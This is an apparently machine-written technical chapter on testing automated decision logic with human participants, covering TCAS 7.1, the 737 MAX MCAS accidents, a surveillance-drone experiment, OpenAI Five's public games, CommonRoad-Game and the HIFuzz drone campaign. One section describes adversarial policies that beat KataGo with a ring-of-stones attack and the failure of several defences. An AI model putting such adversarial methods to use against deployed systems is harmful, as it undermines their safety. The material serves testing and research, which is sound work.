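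### What version 7.1 changed

Version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008, added a check that detects when the aircraft's own crew is not following the instruction and when two aircraft are climbing or descending together with little separation. The computer can then reverse the instructions early enough to help.

Chludzinski compared the old and new versions on about 8.4 million simulated encounters. The simulation timed the aircraft's manoeuvres to be as difficult as possible for TCAS, and an encounter counted as a failure if the aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

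| Encounter | Failures that version 7.1 removed | Failures that version 7.1 added |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 648 | 40 |
| One aircraft with TCAS, one without | 223 | 18 |
| Two aircraft with TCAS, both pilots follow it | 0 | 23 |

These counts are a poor guide to the risk on an ordinary flight because the encounters were deliberately extreme. They do show that protecting people from a pilot who disobeys made the system slightly worse when both pilots obey. Most of the 23 new failures involved an aircraft that was climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute when TCAS instructed it to reverse its vertical direction, and 21 of them also required an uncommon, coarse type of altitude reporting on both aircraft. The designers withdrew an additional change, meant to fix a problem that had appeared only in simulation, because it did too much harm to pilots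 who obeyed.

The simulated pilots in this evaluation either followed an instruction perfectly or ignored it, and none did the opposite. The runs could therefore show that "level off, level off" had few harmful side effects on the geometry of an encounter (it caused 17 failures and removed 60), but not whether real pilots would misunderstand it less often than "adjust vertical speed, adjust". Testers could have found that out by playing both phrases to pilots in a simulator.

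Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand and amended them for decades, and Chludzinski notes that a fix for one type of encounter often made another type worse. For its successor family, ACAS X, developers instead write a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and assign penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of instruction. A computer works backwards from the closest approach to find the instruction with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and stores the results in a table that the aircraft carries.

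With this method, the assumed pilot response affects every entry in the table. If real pilots are slower than the modelled ones, a computer following the table can wait when it should alert at once. A simulation that uses the same pilot model will not reveal the mistake, for the same reason as with the delivery vehicle and its simulated drivers. The drone version, ACAS Xu, also requires an estimate of how a pilot on the ground will respond.

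### The 737 MAX and the alerts left out of the simulator

Boeing used pilots in a simulator to test its assumptions about MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. In the version Boeing first delivered, MCAS acted when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

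Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. A broken sensor could keep the guard true indefinitely, so the software would repeat the cycle as often as the pilots countered it. MCAS had the same weakness as the delivery vehicle at the narrow gap, because neither counted its failed attempts.

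The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out how Boeing expected pilots to respond if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the extra force on the control column and carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure from memory, which includes cutting off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

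In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have used. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this. It told the NTSB that it wanted to examine the response to the movement regardless of the cause.

On a real flight, the false reading that activated MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. None of this happened in the simulator tests. Based on the pilot response it expected, Boeing classified a mistaken activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be. When Boeing extended MCAS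 to lower speeds in 2016, pilots assessed it again in a simulator and the classification stayed the same.

Three crews later faced the full combination.

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several movements, cut off the motor, restored it and cut it off again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few fully | 189 people died |
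| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Cut off the motor with the nose still trimmed down, then apparently restored it | 157 people died |

Each crew responded differently, and the NTSB found that none responded as assumed. Even the crew that landed did not start the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first movement. The accidents exposed this mismatch, which the simulator tests had missed. The NTSB based this finding on preliminary reports, and the board's chairman stressed that it was not analysing the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. Three flights are too few to show how most crews would respond, but they do show that the assumed response was not dependable enough to justify treating the hazard as merely "major".

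A pilot has to work out what is wrong from everything in the cockpit at once, and Boeing's method removed most of what made that difficult. Testers can easily repeat this mistake because isolating one effect makes the result easier to interpret and is usually good experimental practice. They can avoid it by introducing the fault where it would start in a real aircraft. If Boeing's testers had fed the simulator a false sensor reading and let the aircraft's own software produce the consequences, the stick shaker and the alerts would have appeared without anyone having to think of them.

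In September 2019 the NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA. In the one most relevant to testing, it asked for safety assessments that consider "all possible flight deck alerts and indications" (quoted by AVweb). When it announced the recommendations, the NTSB noted that FAA guidance had allowed assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on how several alerts at once might affect those responses. The NTSB wanted the design, procedures or training changed where pilots' actions don't match a manufacturer's assumptions. It also asked for the same review of most other passenger aircraft, and for "robust tools and methods" to validate assumptions about pilots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

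*A Method to Derive Human Integration Requirements for Complex Systems* (Westenhaver, 2025) proposes such a tool that runs without pilots. It models the cockpit displays, the pilot's tasks and the events that trigger them, then runs random combinations to find moments when a task needs information that is not available. A trial model of a drone's control station found several such moments, which did not recur after a design change. Westenhaver acknowledges that nobody has yet checked the predictions against real operators. The method might have shown that a Lion Air pilot would face too many demands at once, but only if the model had included the sensor fault and all its alerts, which Boeing's tests omitted.

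### Operators who did not step in

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* describes a Georgia Tech experiment in which Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 28 non-pilots in a simulated surveillance aircraft. Software flew the aircraft along a coastline while the participant classified ships. The aircraft took damage if it entered the danger zone around an enemy ship.

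The participants worked with two versions of the automated pilot. The "Waypoint" version followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to redirect it around the danger zones. The "Collision Avoidance" version steered around them by itself. At each moment it took the control input it would otherwise have used, *û*, and looked for the nearest input *u* that kept the aircraft out of every zone:

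$$\min_u \lVert u - \hat{u} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}_i \ge -\alpha_i(h_i) \text{ for every enemy ship } i$$

Here *h*ᵢ is positive outside the zone of ship *i* and zero at its edge. The condition limits how fast *h*ᵢ may decrease, and the limit tightens as the aircraft approaches the zone, so the aircraft cannot cross the edge.

This works as long as some input satisfies all the conditions. When zones overlapped or ships closed in from several sides, sometimes no input did. The automated pilot had no branch for that case. It flew on into the danger zone and gave no warning, so the aircraft's safety depended on the participant noticing and choosing another route.

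In most runs the automation helped. Both versions took negligible damage when there were few ships, but with many ships Collision Avoidance took less damage than Waypoint, although its missions lasted longer. The team combined damage and time into a score from 0 to 1. With many ships, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.163 for Waypoint and 0.057 for Collision Avoidance, so the result depended much less on the operator with Collision Avoidance.

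The exceptions were the runs in which the calculation failed. Participants who did not take over let the aircraft fly into a zone, and at least five runs ended with damage far above the rest. Purely simulated runs with enough ships could have exposed the missing branch. People were supposed to compensate for it, but the runs with participants showed that they could not be relied on to do so. Participants who experienced a failure said afterwards that they trusted the system less.

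The researchers also asked a question after each run to test how well participants understood the situation. With many ships, 70.3 per cent passed after flying with Waypoint and 44.4 per cent after flying with Collision Avoidance. With few ships, there was no difference. The researchers suggest that participants either relied too much on the automation or had too much to do. But the questions also differed. The researchers' example for Waypoint with many ships was how many red targets appeared, and the one for Collision Avoidance was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. Part of the drop may reflect a harder question.

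Eye trackers recorded participants looking at the control station just as much with Collision Avoidance as with Waypoint, so those who missed a failure had probably not just been looking out of the window. The display may also have contributed to the missed failures. It drew the planned route as a straight line, although the aircraft needed a wide curve to turn, and several participants complained that the aircraft did not turn when they told it to. An operator who is used to seeing the aircraft leave the line has less reason to worry when it heads towards a danger zone.

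## Choosing the participants' role, instructions and equipment

Testers should choose the participants' role first, because the role limits which parts of the decision logic a person can affect. In the surveillance experiment, a participant steering an enemy ship could have forced the automated pilot into the situation it had no branch for, but only participants acting as operators could show that people do not always intervene.

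### Which role reaches which gap

| Participant's role | Example | Gaps the role can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Other road user or opponent | Driver of the oncoming car | Guards that depend on a response, and wrong estimates of how people respond |
| Operator or supervisor | Remote operator who approves a manoeuvre | Branches that wait for a person's command or leave a problem to a person |
| Teammate | Player on the software's own side | Assumptions that a partner shares the plan or knows what to do |
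| Test director | Tester who takes over a scripted car mid-run | Branches that only a rare combination of events can trigger |

The role of another road user is the natural choice for a participant when the system's decisions depend on what that road user does next. At the narrow gap in the earlier example, a participant driving the oncoming car can trigger the transition from "enter" back to "wait". A group of such participants can also show how often drivers yield, which the delivery vehicle needs in order to compare its two options.

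Giving a participant the role of operator tests the assumption that a person will respond, or take over, when the software runs out of options. Knauss, Schröder and colleagues (2017) questioned 26 vehicle testing specialists in 2015 and 2016 for *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles*, and identified the handover between driver and vehicle as one of five main challenges. The specialists also valued simulation as a safe way to study human behaviour, since people might "use the system differently than expected".

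Having participants act as teammates matters when the software has only ever worked with copies of itself. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, was trained this way. In the game, two teams of five attack each other's base, and during training the software controlled all five characters on both sides. In 2019 its developers let people play alongside it on the same team. One player, Sheever, said that a software teammate had died trying to help her, as if it were sure she knew what she was doing, when she didn't. OpenAI (2019) published the remark as praise. A tester might read it as a hint that the software couldn't recognise a partner's mistake, although one player's impression is weak evidence.

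A test director watches the run and takes over a scripted actor when an opportunity arises. If a scripted van happens to stop beside the narrow gap just as the delivery vehicle backs out, the director can make the van pull away at that moment. Free play might need thousands of runs to produce that combination. *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed with functions that would suit this role. A driver can switch cars mid-run, and the experimenter can add an obstacle or change a car's speed at any time.

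In August 2018, spectators did part of a director's job by choosing OpenAI Five's heroes for its third game against a team of strong players. OpenAI Five had won the first two games, and the spectators chose heroes that would put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI (2018) reported that the human team won the third game. If the software had picked its own heroes, it would probably not have ended up at such a disadvantage, so its developers would have learned little from ordinary matches about how it coped with one.

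Directors have an unfair advantage because they see the whole scene and may know what the software is about to do. Their runs can show that a branch is faulty but not how often real traffic would reach it.

### Free play, prompts and rewards

In free play, participants get an ordinary goal, such as driving to the end of the street, and no hint of what the tester hopes to see. Testers need these runs to estimate how often people yield, because prompts and rewards would change how people behave. The drawback is that testers seldom see rare behaviour. If one driver in a hundred hesitates in the way that traps the delivery vehicle, a tester will see it about once in a hundred runs.

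Even a little advance information can spoil free play. Dong and colleagues told their four drivers what would happen in each scenario and advised them to drive conservatively. That was reasonable for demonstrating a testbed, but a response rate from those runs would apply to drivers who had been warned and told to be careful. The Delft researchers who studied motorway merging instead let participants believe that they were driving only against each other.

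With prompted deviations, the tester tells the participant what to do and when, through an earpiece or a cue on the screen, as in the drone campaign described in the next section. At the narrow gap, the prompt could be "move forward when the vehicle starts, and stop when it backs out", which exposes the endless loop in a single run. A script could make the same moves, but a person adds what the tester didn't specify: how long they take to respond, how firmly they carry out the move, and what they do after it.

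The aviation cases suggest four deviations to start with. A person can respond late or not at all, as when participants in the surveillance experiment let the aircraft fly on. They can also act against the instruction, as the Tupolev crew did by descending, or keep repeating the same response, as the Lion Air pilots did against MCAS.

The timing of a prompt needs as much care as its content. Suppose a guard is faulty for only 0.3 seconds of a six-second manoeuvre. A response that always comes two seconds in will hit that window every time or never. If the moment is random, each run has a 5 per cent chance of hitting it, and after *n* runs the chance of at least one hit is:

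$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

The chance of at least one response hitting the window is 64 per cent after 20 runs and 90 per cent after 45. Twenty responses spaced exactly 0.3 seconds apart would be certain to hit it, but people's reaction times vary too much for that. The tester can instead spread the prompts evenly, shuffle their order so that participants can't anticipate them, and record when each response came. Further prompts can then be aimed at the intervals that are still empty. If the log shows the system's current state, the tester can also tie the prompt to a transition, such as the moment the vehicle switches to "enter".

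Testers can also reward participants for making the system fail. The reward needs rules, because otherwise the easiest way to earn it is to ram a stationary vehicle. The rules might require participants to obey traffic law, or count a collision only if a competent driver in the system's place could have avoided it. Rewarding participants brings out tricks that nobody thought to put in a prompt, but it can't be used to estimate how common those tricks are, because ordinary drivers don't have the same incentive.

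The choice between naive and expert participants depends largely on the instructions they will receive. Free play needs people who resemble the road users the system will meet and who don't know how it works. Prompted runs need people who can respond quickly to a cue. Experts are better suited to rewarded play because they know what normal performance looks like and can recognise a weakness worth trying again. The system's developers are a doubtful choice of expert because, although they know its guards in detail, they may share the assumption that caused the gap.

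A participant who does all three kinds of run should do free play first, because after an hour of hunting for failures they can't go back to driving like a member of the public.

### Finding deviations with a hazard analysis

Testers can take the list of prompts from a hazard analysis, so they rely less on inspiration. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant's design and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late", to every flow and operation. Testers can apply the same words to a response that the decision logic expects from a person.

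Suppose the delivery vehicle now requests a remote operator's permission before entering the narrow stretch, and its logic is designed to receive "approve" or "refuse" within five seconds.

| Guide word | What the operator does | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| No | Never answers | Whether the logic has a branch for silence or leaves the vehicle blocking the street |
| Late | Approves after 12 seconds | Whether the vehicle checks again that the stretch is free |
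| Early | Presses "approve" before the request appears | Whether the software stores the answer and applies it later |
| More | Presses "approve" twice | Whether the second press also approves the next request |
| Reverse | Approves, then refuses when the vehicle is halfway through | Whether the vehicle stops, backs out or carries on |
| Other than | Answers a request from a different vehicle | Whether the logic checks which request the answer belongs to |

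STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the accidents the team wants to prevent. The team draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back, then asks how each command could be unsafe. A command may be missing, harmful in the circumstances, too early, too late or out of order. A continuous command may also stop too soon or last too long. Asking about duration adds a case that is missing from the table, in which an operator holds down a "creep forward" button and lets go when the vehicle is halfway through.

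In the next step of STPA, the analyst asks why somebody would give the unsafe command, and the answer helps the tester design the scene. For example, an operator might approve late because the video from the vehicle froze for eight seconds. If the tester freezes the video without prompting the operators, some may respond late, and others may do something that isn't on the list. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not include this step.

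If the logic depends on a person at ten points, applying six guide words to each produces a list of 60 deviations, even before varying the timing. A script can test many of these without a participant, for example by pressing "approve" twice. Testers can then use participants only for the deviations that depend on what a person sees, believes or does next.

The method also works only on interactions the team has already written down. A specialist in the study by Knauss and colleagues called it "almost impossible to think about all possible traffic scenarios". Rewarded play is a way to look for interactions the team missed.

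### Rewarded play in Dota 2 and Go

The largest experiments in rewarded play come from games, where the prize was mostly prestige. From 18 to 21 April 2019, days after OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OpenAI let anyone play against it and published the results on a leaderboard. It wanted to know whether people could exploit the program or find a reliable way to beat it. It already knew that clever strategies could defeat its earlier program for one-on-one games.

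*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of 7,257 games of Dota 2 between software and 3,193 human teams. The software won 99.4 per cent of the games and lost 42, to 29 of the teams. However, the human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play had properly begun. The software lost about 1 per cent of the games that teams played to the end.

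The software's first loss came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, and a single team accounted for ten of the 42 losses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). OpenAI had switched off the software's learning for the event, so teams could repeat whatever had worked, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. A reposted news item, *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*, attributes the ten wins to consistent "split-pushing", which means attacking in several places to divide the defenders. This source is weak, but a streak of ten suggests a repeatable method rather than luck.

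OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, drew the opposite lesson. He told GamesBeat that players had catalogued every weakness and that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-written game software. He had an interest in saying so, but the figures largely support him. The winners were also much stronger than typical players, with an average rating of 6,500, when 5,000 was enough for roughly the top 5 per cent.

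OpenAI's software had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against current and earlier versions of itself, yet a few experts found a way to beat it within four days. A test with a few dozen ordinary players would very probably have found nothing. The rules also prevented players from exploiting some of the software's known limits. Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed items that let a player control several units at once, because its software couldn't handle them.

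People learned to exploit a weakness in the Go program KataGo after another program found it. KataGo is far stronger than any human player and chooses its moves by a form of option evaluation. A neural network estimates who is winning in a given position, and a search looks ahead from the candidate moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could look up which moves KataGo's network would favour in any position, information that testers normally have about their own system.

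The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo played with little or no search. The researchers then prohibited such passes and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones. KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. The new attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it.

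Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. The result made the news in early 2023, though CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) dates his win to 2022. (CHAI is a research centre for AI safety at Berkeley.)

The attacking program needed more than a million games to work out the plan, which is evidence against relying on people alone to find gaps. Pelrine's games showed that a person can exploit the weakness at a board, despite imperfect memory and human errors. The equivalent for a vehicle would be to have a search program find a dangerous sequence of moves and then ask participants to reproduce it with a steering wheel. If nobody can, the sequence is less urgent to fix.

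The fault in KataGo was hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the work of KataGo's developer, who had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The improved version never lost to the original attacker, but the researchers retrained that attacker using 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence, and the attacker then won 92 per cent of games. The second defence was nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. The final version of KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81 per cent of games against it at a moderate search depth. The third defence, a different type of neural network, was just as vulnerable to ring attacks.

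More search made some of the attacks less effective, but each defence worked much better against the attacks used in its training than against new variants, even though people find the variants about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which the program meets only opponents that choose moves exactly as it does. Using one driver model for both the planner and the simulated traffic creates a similar problem. After fixing a fault, a tester should therefore let participants try again to break the system, with the freedom to vary their approach.

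### CommonRoad-Game, step by step

Testing a vehicle with people requires equipment that lets a person and the real decision logic share one road in real time. Bi and Wang (2026) present a small system of this kind in *CommonRoad-Game*. It builds on CommonRoad, a standard format for traffic scenarios that researchers use to compare planners, and shows the road from above on an ordinary screen. The participant drives with a keyboard or with a gaming wheel and pedals. A run proceeds like this:

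1. Every 10 milliseconds, the main program reads the participant's controls and moves their car.
2. In the same step it moves the automated car along the latest path from the planner, checks the participant's car for collisions and updates the picture.
3. Every tenth step, or every 100 milliseconds, it sends the planner the state of the automated car and a short forecast of where the participant's car will go.
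4. The planner calculates a new path in a separate thread, which means that the main program carries on without waiting for it. Until the new path arrives, the automated car follows the old one. If the planner is still busy at the next 100-millisecond mark, the program skips that request.
5. At the end of each step, the program compares its progress with the clock. If it is early, it waits. If it has fallen behind, it stops updating the picture until it catches up, and if the delay grows too large, it restarts the schedule from the current time.

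The participant's car moves according to real elapsed time, so a slow simulation step does not slow the car down. Bi and Wang compared this method with a simple version without clock correction.

| Measure | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per 10 ms step | 4.1 ms | 22.8 ms |
| Largest accumulated error | 90.7 ms | 1,998.5 ms |
| Steps that took too long | 37.7% | 56.4% |

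The correction helps, since a simulation that runs two seconds late is useless for testing reactions. But more than a third of the steps still overran, and at its slowest the corrected version ran at a tenth of real speed. The paper's table gives the largest accumulated error as 91 milliseconds, but its text says about 200. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 1.4 metres in 91 milliseconds and 3 metres in 200.

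In Bi and Wang's driving demonstrations, a person used a keyboard to steer a car in front of the automated car and stop, blocking its way. One planner, based on the intelligent driver model, stopped behind the human's car. Another, which compares many candidate paths, changed lane and came closer to it. Bi and Wang describe the evaluation both as live keyboard driving and as the replay of a recorded drive, so the person may not have been responding to each planner. They did not run a study with participants or trace any fault in either planner.

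The forecast in step 3 needs care because it assumes that the participant will hold both speed and steering. If a driver changes lane at 15 metres per second with the front wheels turned by one degree, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase follows a curve with a radius of about 155 metres. A three-second forecast along this curve puts the car 6.5 metres to the side, almost two lanes over, but a real driver would straighten up after the first lane. The planner might brake hard for a car that was never going to cross its path, and the tester would record a gap caused by the simulator's forecast rather than the planner's logic.

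A production vehicle may have its own software for predicting other drivers, and that software may wrongly predict that they will yield. If the simulator supplies the forecast instead, the vehicle's software never runs and the test can miss the fault. Testers should connect the vehicle's own predictor if possible, and otherwise store the simulator's forecast with every run so that they can compare it with what the participant did.

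### Miniature cars and virtual-reality headsets

The testbed of Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua University combines physical and virtual cars in the same traffic. Miniature cars drive on a 1:14 scale model road, on a table measuring 9 by 5 metres. A game engine simulates more cars on a full-size virtual copy of that road, and a server links the two so that each car responds to all the others. Participants can drive a miniature or a virtual car, using one of three gaming wheels or a commercial simulator with a moving cabin.

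The physical cars add noise and delays that simulations tend to leave out, and their speeds fluctuated noticeably more than those of the virtual cars. With several drivers at once, one person's reaction can also affect the next person's. In the main experiment, four human-driven cars and four automated cars drove in a line. When the leading car briefly changed speed, the automated cars damped the disturbance, while the human drivers amplified it.

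In a second experiment the leading car braked, and three collisions followed, although the drivers knew it would brake and had been advised to be careful. Dong and colleagues conclude that the automated cars' controller has limits in mixed traffic. But converted to full scale, the leading car slowed from about 10 to 1 kilometre per hour at 0.28 metres per second squared, which takes nine seconds. An attentive driver on a real road would rarely hit a car that slowed so gently, so the gaming controls, the view on the screen or the drivers' unfamiliarity with both may have contributed to the collisions.

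The testbed also discards control inputs outside a set range, to guard against sudden excessive commands. This protects the miniature cars, but a frightened driver who wrenches the wheel produces such a command. If the server discards it, the experiment doesn't test how the automated cars respond to the swerve.

Participants who play pedestrians need different equipment. On a test track, the "pedestrian" is usually a soft dummy on a moving platform, which can be hit safely but doesn't react. In a virtual-reality rig, the participant wears a headset and walks from a simulated kerb across a tracked floor while the simulation moves the automated vehicle. The participant can hesitate, step back or wave the vehicle on without any risk of being hit by it. The tester has to make sure that the vehicle's software receives these movements, because a wave has no effect on the decision logic if the simulation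 passes on only a position and a speed.

People tend to underestimate distances when wearing a virtual-reality headset. A participant who thinks the vehicle is nearer than it is may reject a gap they would accept on a real street, so the runs would overstate how often pedestrians give way. The size of the room also limits how far participants can walk, which makes a narrow street easier to test than a wide junction.

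| Equipment | Best suited to | Likely source of false findings |
|---|---|---|
| CommonRoad-Game | Quick, cheap tests of a planner against one driver | Forecast of the participant's path, keyboard controls, overrunning steps |
| Digital-twin testbed | Chains of reactions among several drivers and cars | Filtered inputs, miniature-car dynamics |
| Virtual-reality pedestrian rig | Hesitation, stepping back and eye contact at a crossing | Misjudged distances, movements that the software never receives |

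The cheapest of these is probably enough for early work on guards, because a loop like the one at the narrow gap will appear on any screen. Estimates of how often people yield depend much more on what participants can see and feel. A later section discusses how far simulator results carry over to the road.

### How lag and poor controls produce false findings

Suppose the planner in CommonRoad-Game needs 250 milliseconds for each calculation on the tester's computer, and a participant brakes just after the program has sent the planner a request. The planner is still busy at the next two 100-millisecond marks, so it first receives the braking data after 300 milliseconds, and the automated car gets its new path after 550. On the vehicle's own, faster computer, the calculation might take 50 milliseconds, and the new path would arrive after 150. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 6 metres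 in the extra 400 milliseconds, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

Published figures for lag often cover only part of this chain. Dong and colleagues report an average of 0.66 milliseconds for the connection between the driving simulators and the server. But the server sends control commands only 50 times a second, so a command may wait there for up to 20 milliseconds, and drawing the picture adds more. The relevant lag is the total from the participant's movement to the system's response and back to the participant's eyes. A tester can measure the participant's half of it by filming the steering wheel and the screen together with a high-speed camera.

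Controls can distort a response as well as delay it. A key is either up or down, so CommonRoad-Game turns a key press into a gradual movement of the pedal. The brake takes 0.4 seconds to reach full travel, which adds a little under 2 metres to an emergency stop from 15 metres per second. Keyboard drivers can also use at most 65 per cent of the steering range. A participant who seems to brake late or swerve too little may have been trying to brake or steer harder than the controls allowed.

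Jerky motion on the display causes a similar problem. In Bi and Wang's description, the automated car takes its position from the most recent point on its planned path, and these points are 100 milliseconds apart. Unless the display smooths the motion, a car at 15 metres per second would advance in jumps of 1.5 metres. Participants might mistake these jumps for erratic driving and keep their distance from the car even though its planner was working well.

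A comparison run with only human participants is the most useful check. In the Delft merging study, trials between two people gave a baseline for the equipment and the task. Dong and colleagues' three collisions are hard to interpret without such runs. If an all-human line of cars had also collided while the leader slowed gently, the equipment would be the first thing to suspect.

Testers can also add lag on purpose. If an extra 50 milliseconds causes many more failures, the result depends on timing that the simulator may not reproduce correctly. If the failures stay the same, as they would for the endless loop at the narrow gap, lag is an unlikely cause. Testers can check the effect of the controls in the same way, by repeating a few runs with pedals instead of a keyboard.

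For each surprising run, the log should show when the participant acted, when the planner received that information and when the new path took effect. The tester can then replay the participant's recorded inputs with the planner's timing set to match the real vehicle. If the failure still occurs, the decision logic is probably at fault. A failure that disappears may still be real, because the participant might have acted differently if the vehicle had responded sooner, so testers need a new run with a person to find out. Testers should set the limit for acceptable lag before the first run, because they may be tempted to blame the equipment for unwelcome failures.

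## A drone test campaign, from automated runs to human runs

HIFuzz is a method for testing how a drone's software copes with human mistakes. It starts with hundreds of automated runs, repeats a few dozen of them with a person at the controls, and ends with real flights. The name comes from fuzzing, in which testers feed a program many odd inputs to see what breaks. In HIFuzz, those inputs are the drone operator's actions.

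A team led from the University of Notre Dame applied the method to DroneResponse, its own system for search-and-rescue drones. The team described the campaign in an October 2023 preprint of *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) and published the final paper in May 2024 (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024). Some details that appear only in the preprint affect how much can be credited to the human runs.

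### Three levels of testing

Each DroneResponse drone has two layers of decision logic. The upper layer, the onboard pilot, is a state machine with states such as "take off", "fly to waypoint" and "search". The lower layer is PX4, an open-source flight controller with its own state machine of flight modes. In offboard mode, PX4 follows commands from the onboard pilot. In position mode, a person flies the drone and PX4 holds its height and position. In stabilised mode, PX4 only keeps the drone level, so the person flying it needs much more skill. A remote pilot normally supervises, but can take over by flipping a switch on a handheld radio controller.

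In spring 2023 one of these drones crossed its geofence (a virtual boundary), left its route and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The remote pilot had not set what the drone should do at the boundary, had left the throttle slightly above neutral, lost track of the drone and reacted too late. The team looked for weaknesses in the design that let ordinary mistakes do so much harm, because it considered blaming the pilot short-sighted.

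| Level | Who operates the drone | Where it flies | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proxy human (software that issues the inputs a human operator would issue) | Simulation | Try many combinations quickly |
| 2 | A person with a real radio controller | The same simulation | Repeat selected tests with real inputs and learn what the operator notices |
| 3 | A person with a real radio controller | Outdoors, with a real drone | Check that a repair works |

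The testers choose which runs go from level 1 to level 2. Before anything goes on to level 3, they analyse the hazards, repair the fault and repeat the test in simulation.

### How one test is specified

A test consists of a mission, the weather and a list of actions for each person involved. Each action has a required flight mode and flight state that the drone must be in beforehand. In the paper's example, a drone flies a simple route in a 20-knot northerly wind.

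| Role | Device | Action | Required mode | Required state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | Radio controller | Move the throttle to +1 | Offboard | Taking off |
| Remote pilot | Radio controller | Switch to stabilised mode | Offboard | Flying |
| Mission commander | Computer screen | Press "return to launch" | Stabilised | Flying |

A program called the test runner starts the mission and monitors the drone. Once the drone's mode and state match those specified for the test, the test runner signals the proxy human to act, after a delay that varies between tests. If they never match, the run counts as untested rather than passed, even if the mission ends without problems, because the planned mistake was never made.

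At level 2, the test runner sends the same instructions to a phone app. One screen shows the person which action is coming, and the next signals when to do it. Without these prompts, a person could hardly time the action correctly, because many of the drone's internal states are invisible from outside.

### From 272 issues to 29 human runs

The team read 272 issues that developers had logged between July 2021 and August 2023, and chose two incidents involving operators. One was the geofence flight. In the other, a pilot took over by switching to stabilised mode with the throttle down, and the drone wobbled and landed hard.

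According to the 2023 preprint, testing every combination of settings and actions would have required nearly nine million configurations. The team kept only the factors relevant to the two incidents, such as throttle position, geofence settings and flight mode. It limited operator actions to changing mode, moving the throttle and stopping the motors.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Logged issues reviewed | 272 |
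| Incidents chosen | 2 |
| Possible configurations, before varying the timing | about 160,524 |
| Automated runs | 700 |
| Clusters of similar runs | 9 |
| Runs repeated with a person | 29 |
| Human runs judged problematic | 19 |
| Human runs judged acceptable | 10 |

The 700 runs covered about 0.4 per cent of the configurations. The software labelled a run abnormal if the drone flew too high, took too long, landed too fast or failed to complete its mission.

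To choose runs for people, the team grouped the 700 into clusters. Each run becomes a point whose coordinates describe its settings and results, and the clustering program looks for groups that make this sum small:

$$\text{WCSS} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_i} \lVert x - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

Here *k* is the number of clusters, *C*ᵢ is one cluster, *x* is a run in it and *μ*ᵢ is the cluster's centre. The within-cluster sum of squares adds up the squared distance of every run from the centre of its cluster. More clusters can always reduce this sum, down to zero when every run has its own cluster, so testers look for the "elbow", the point after which an extra cluster reduces it only a little.

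This gave nine clusters. If a cluster contained abnormal runs, the team took the one nearest the centre as typical of the group, then looked through the runs near the edges for unusual cases. Reducing the 700 runs to 29 took only about an hour.

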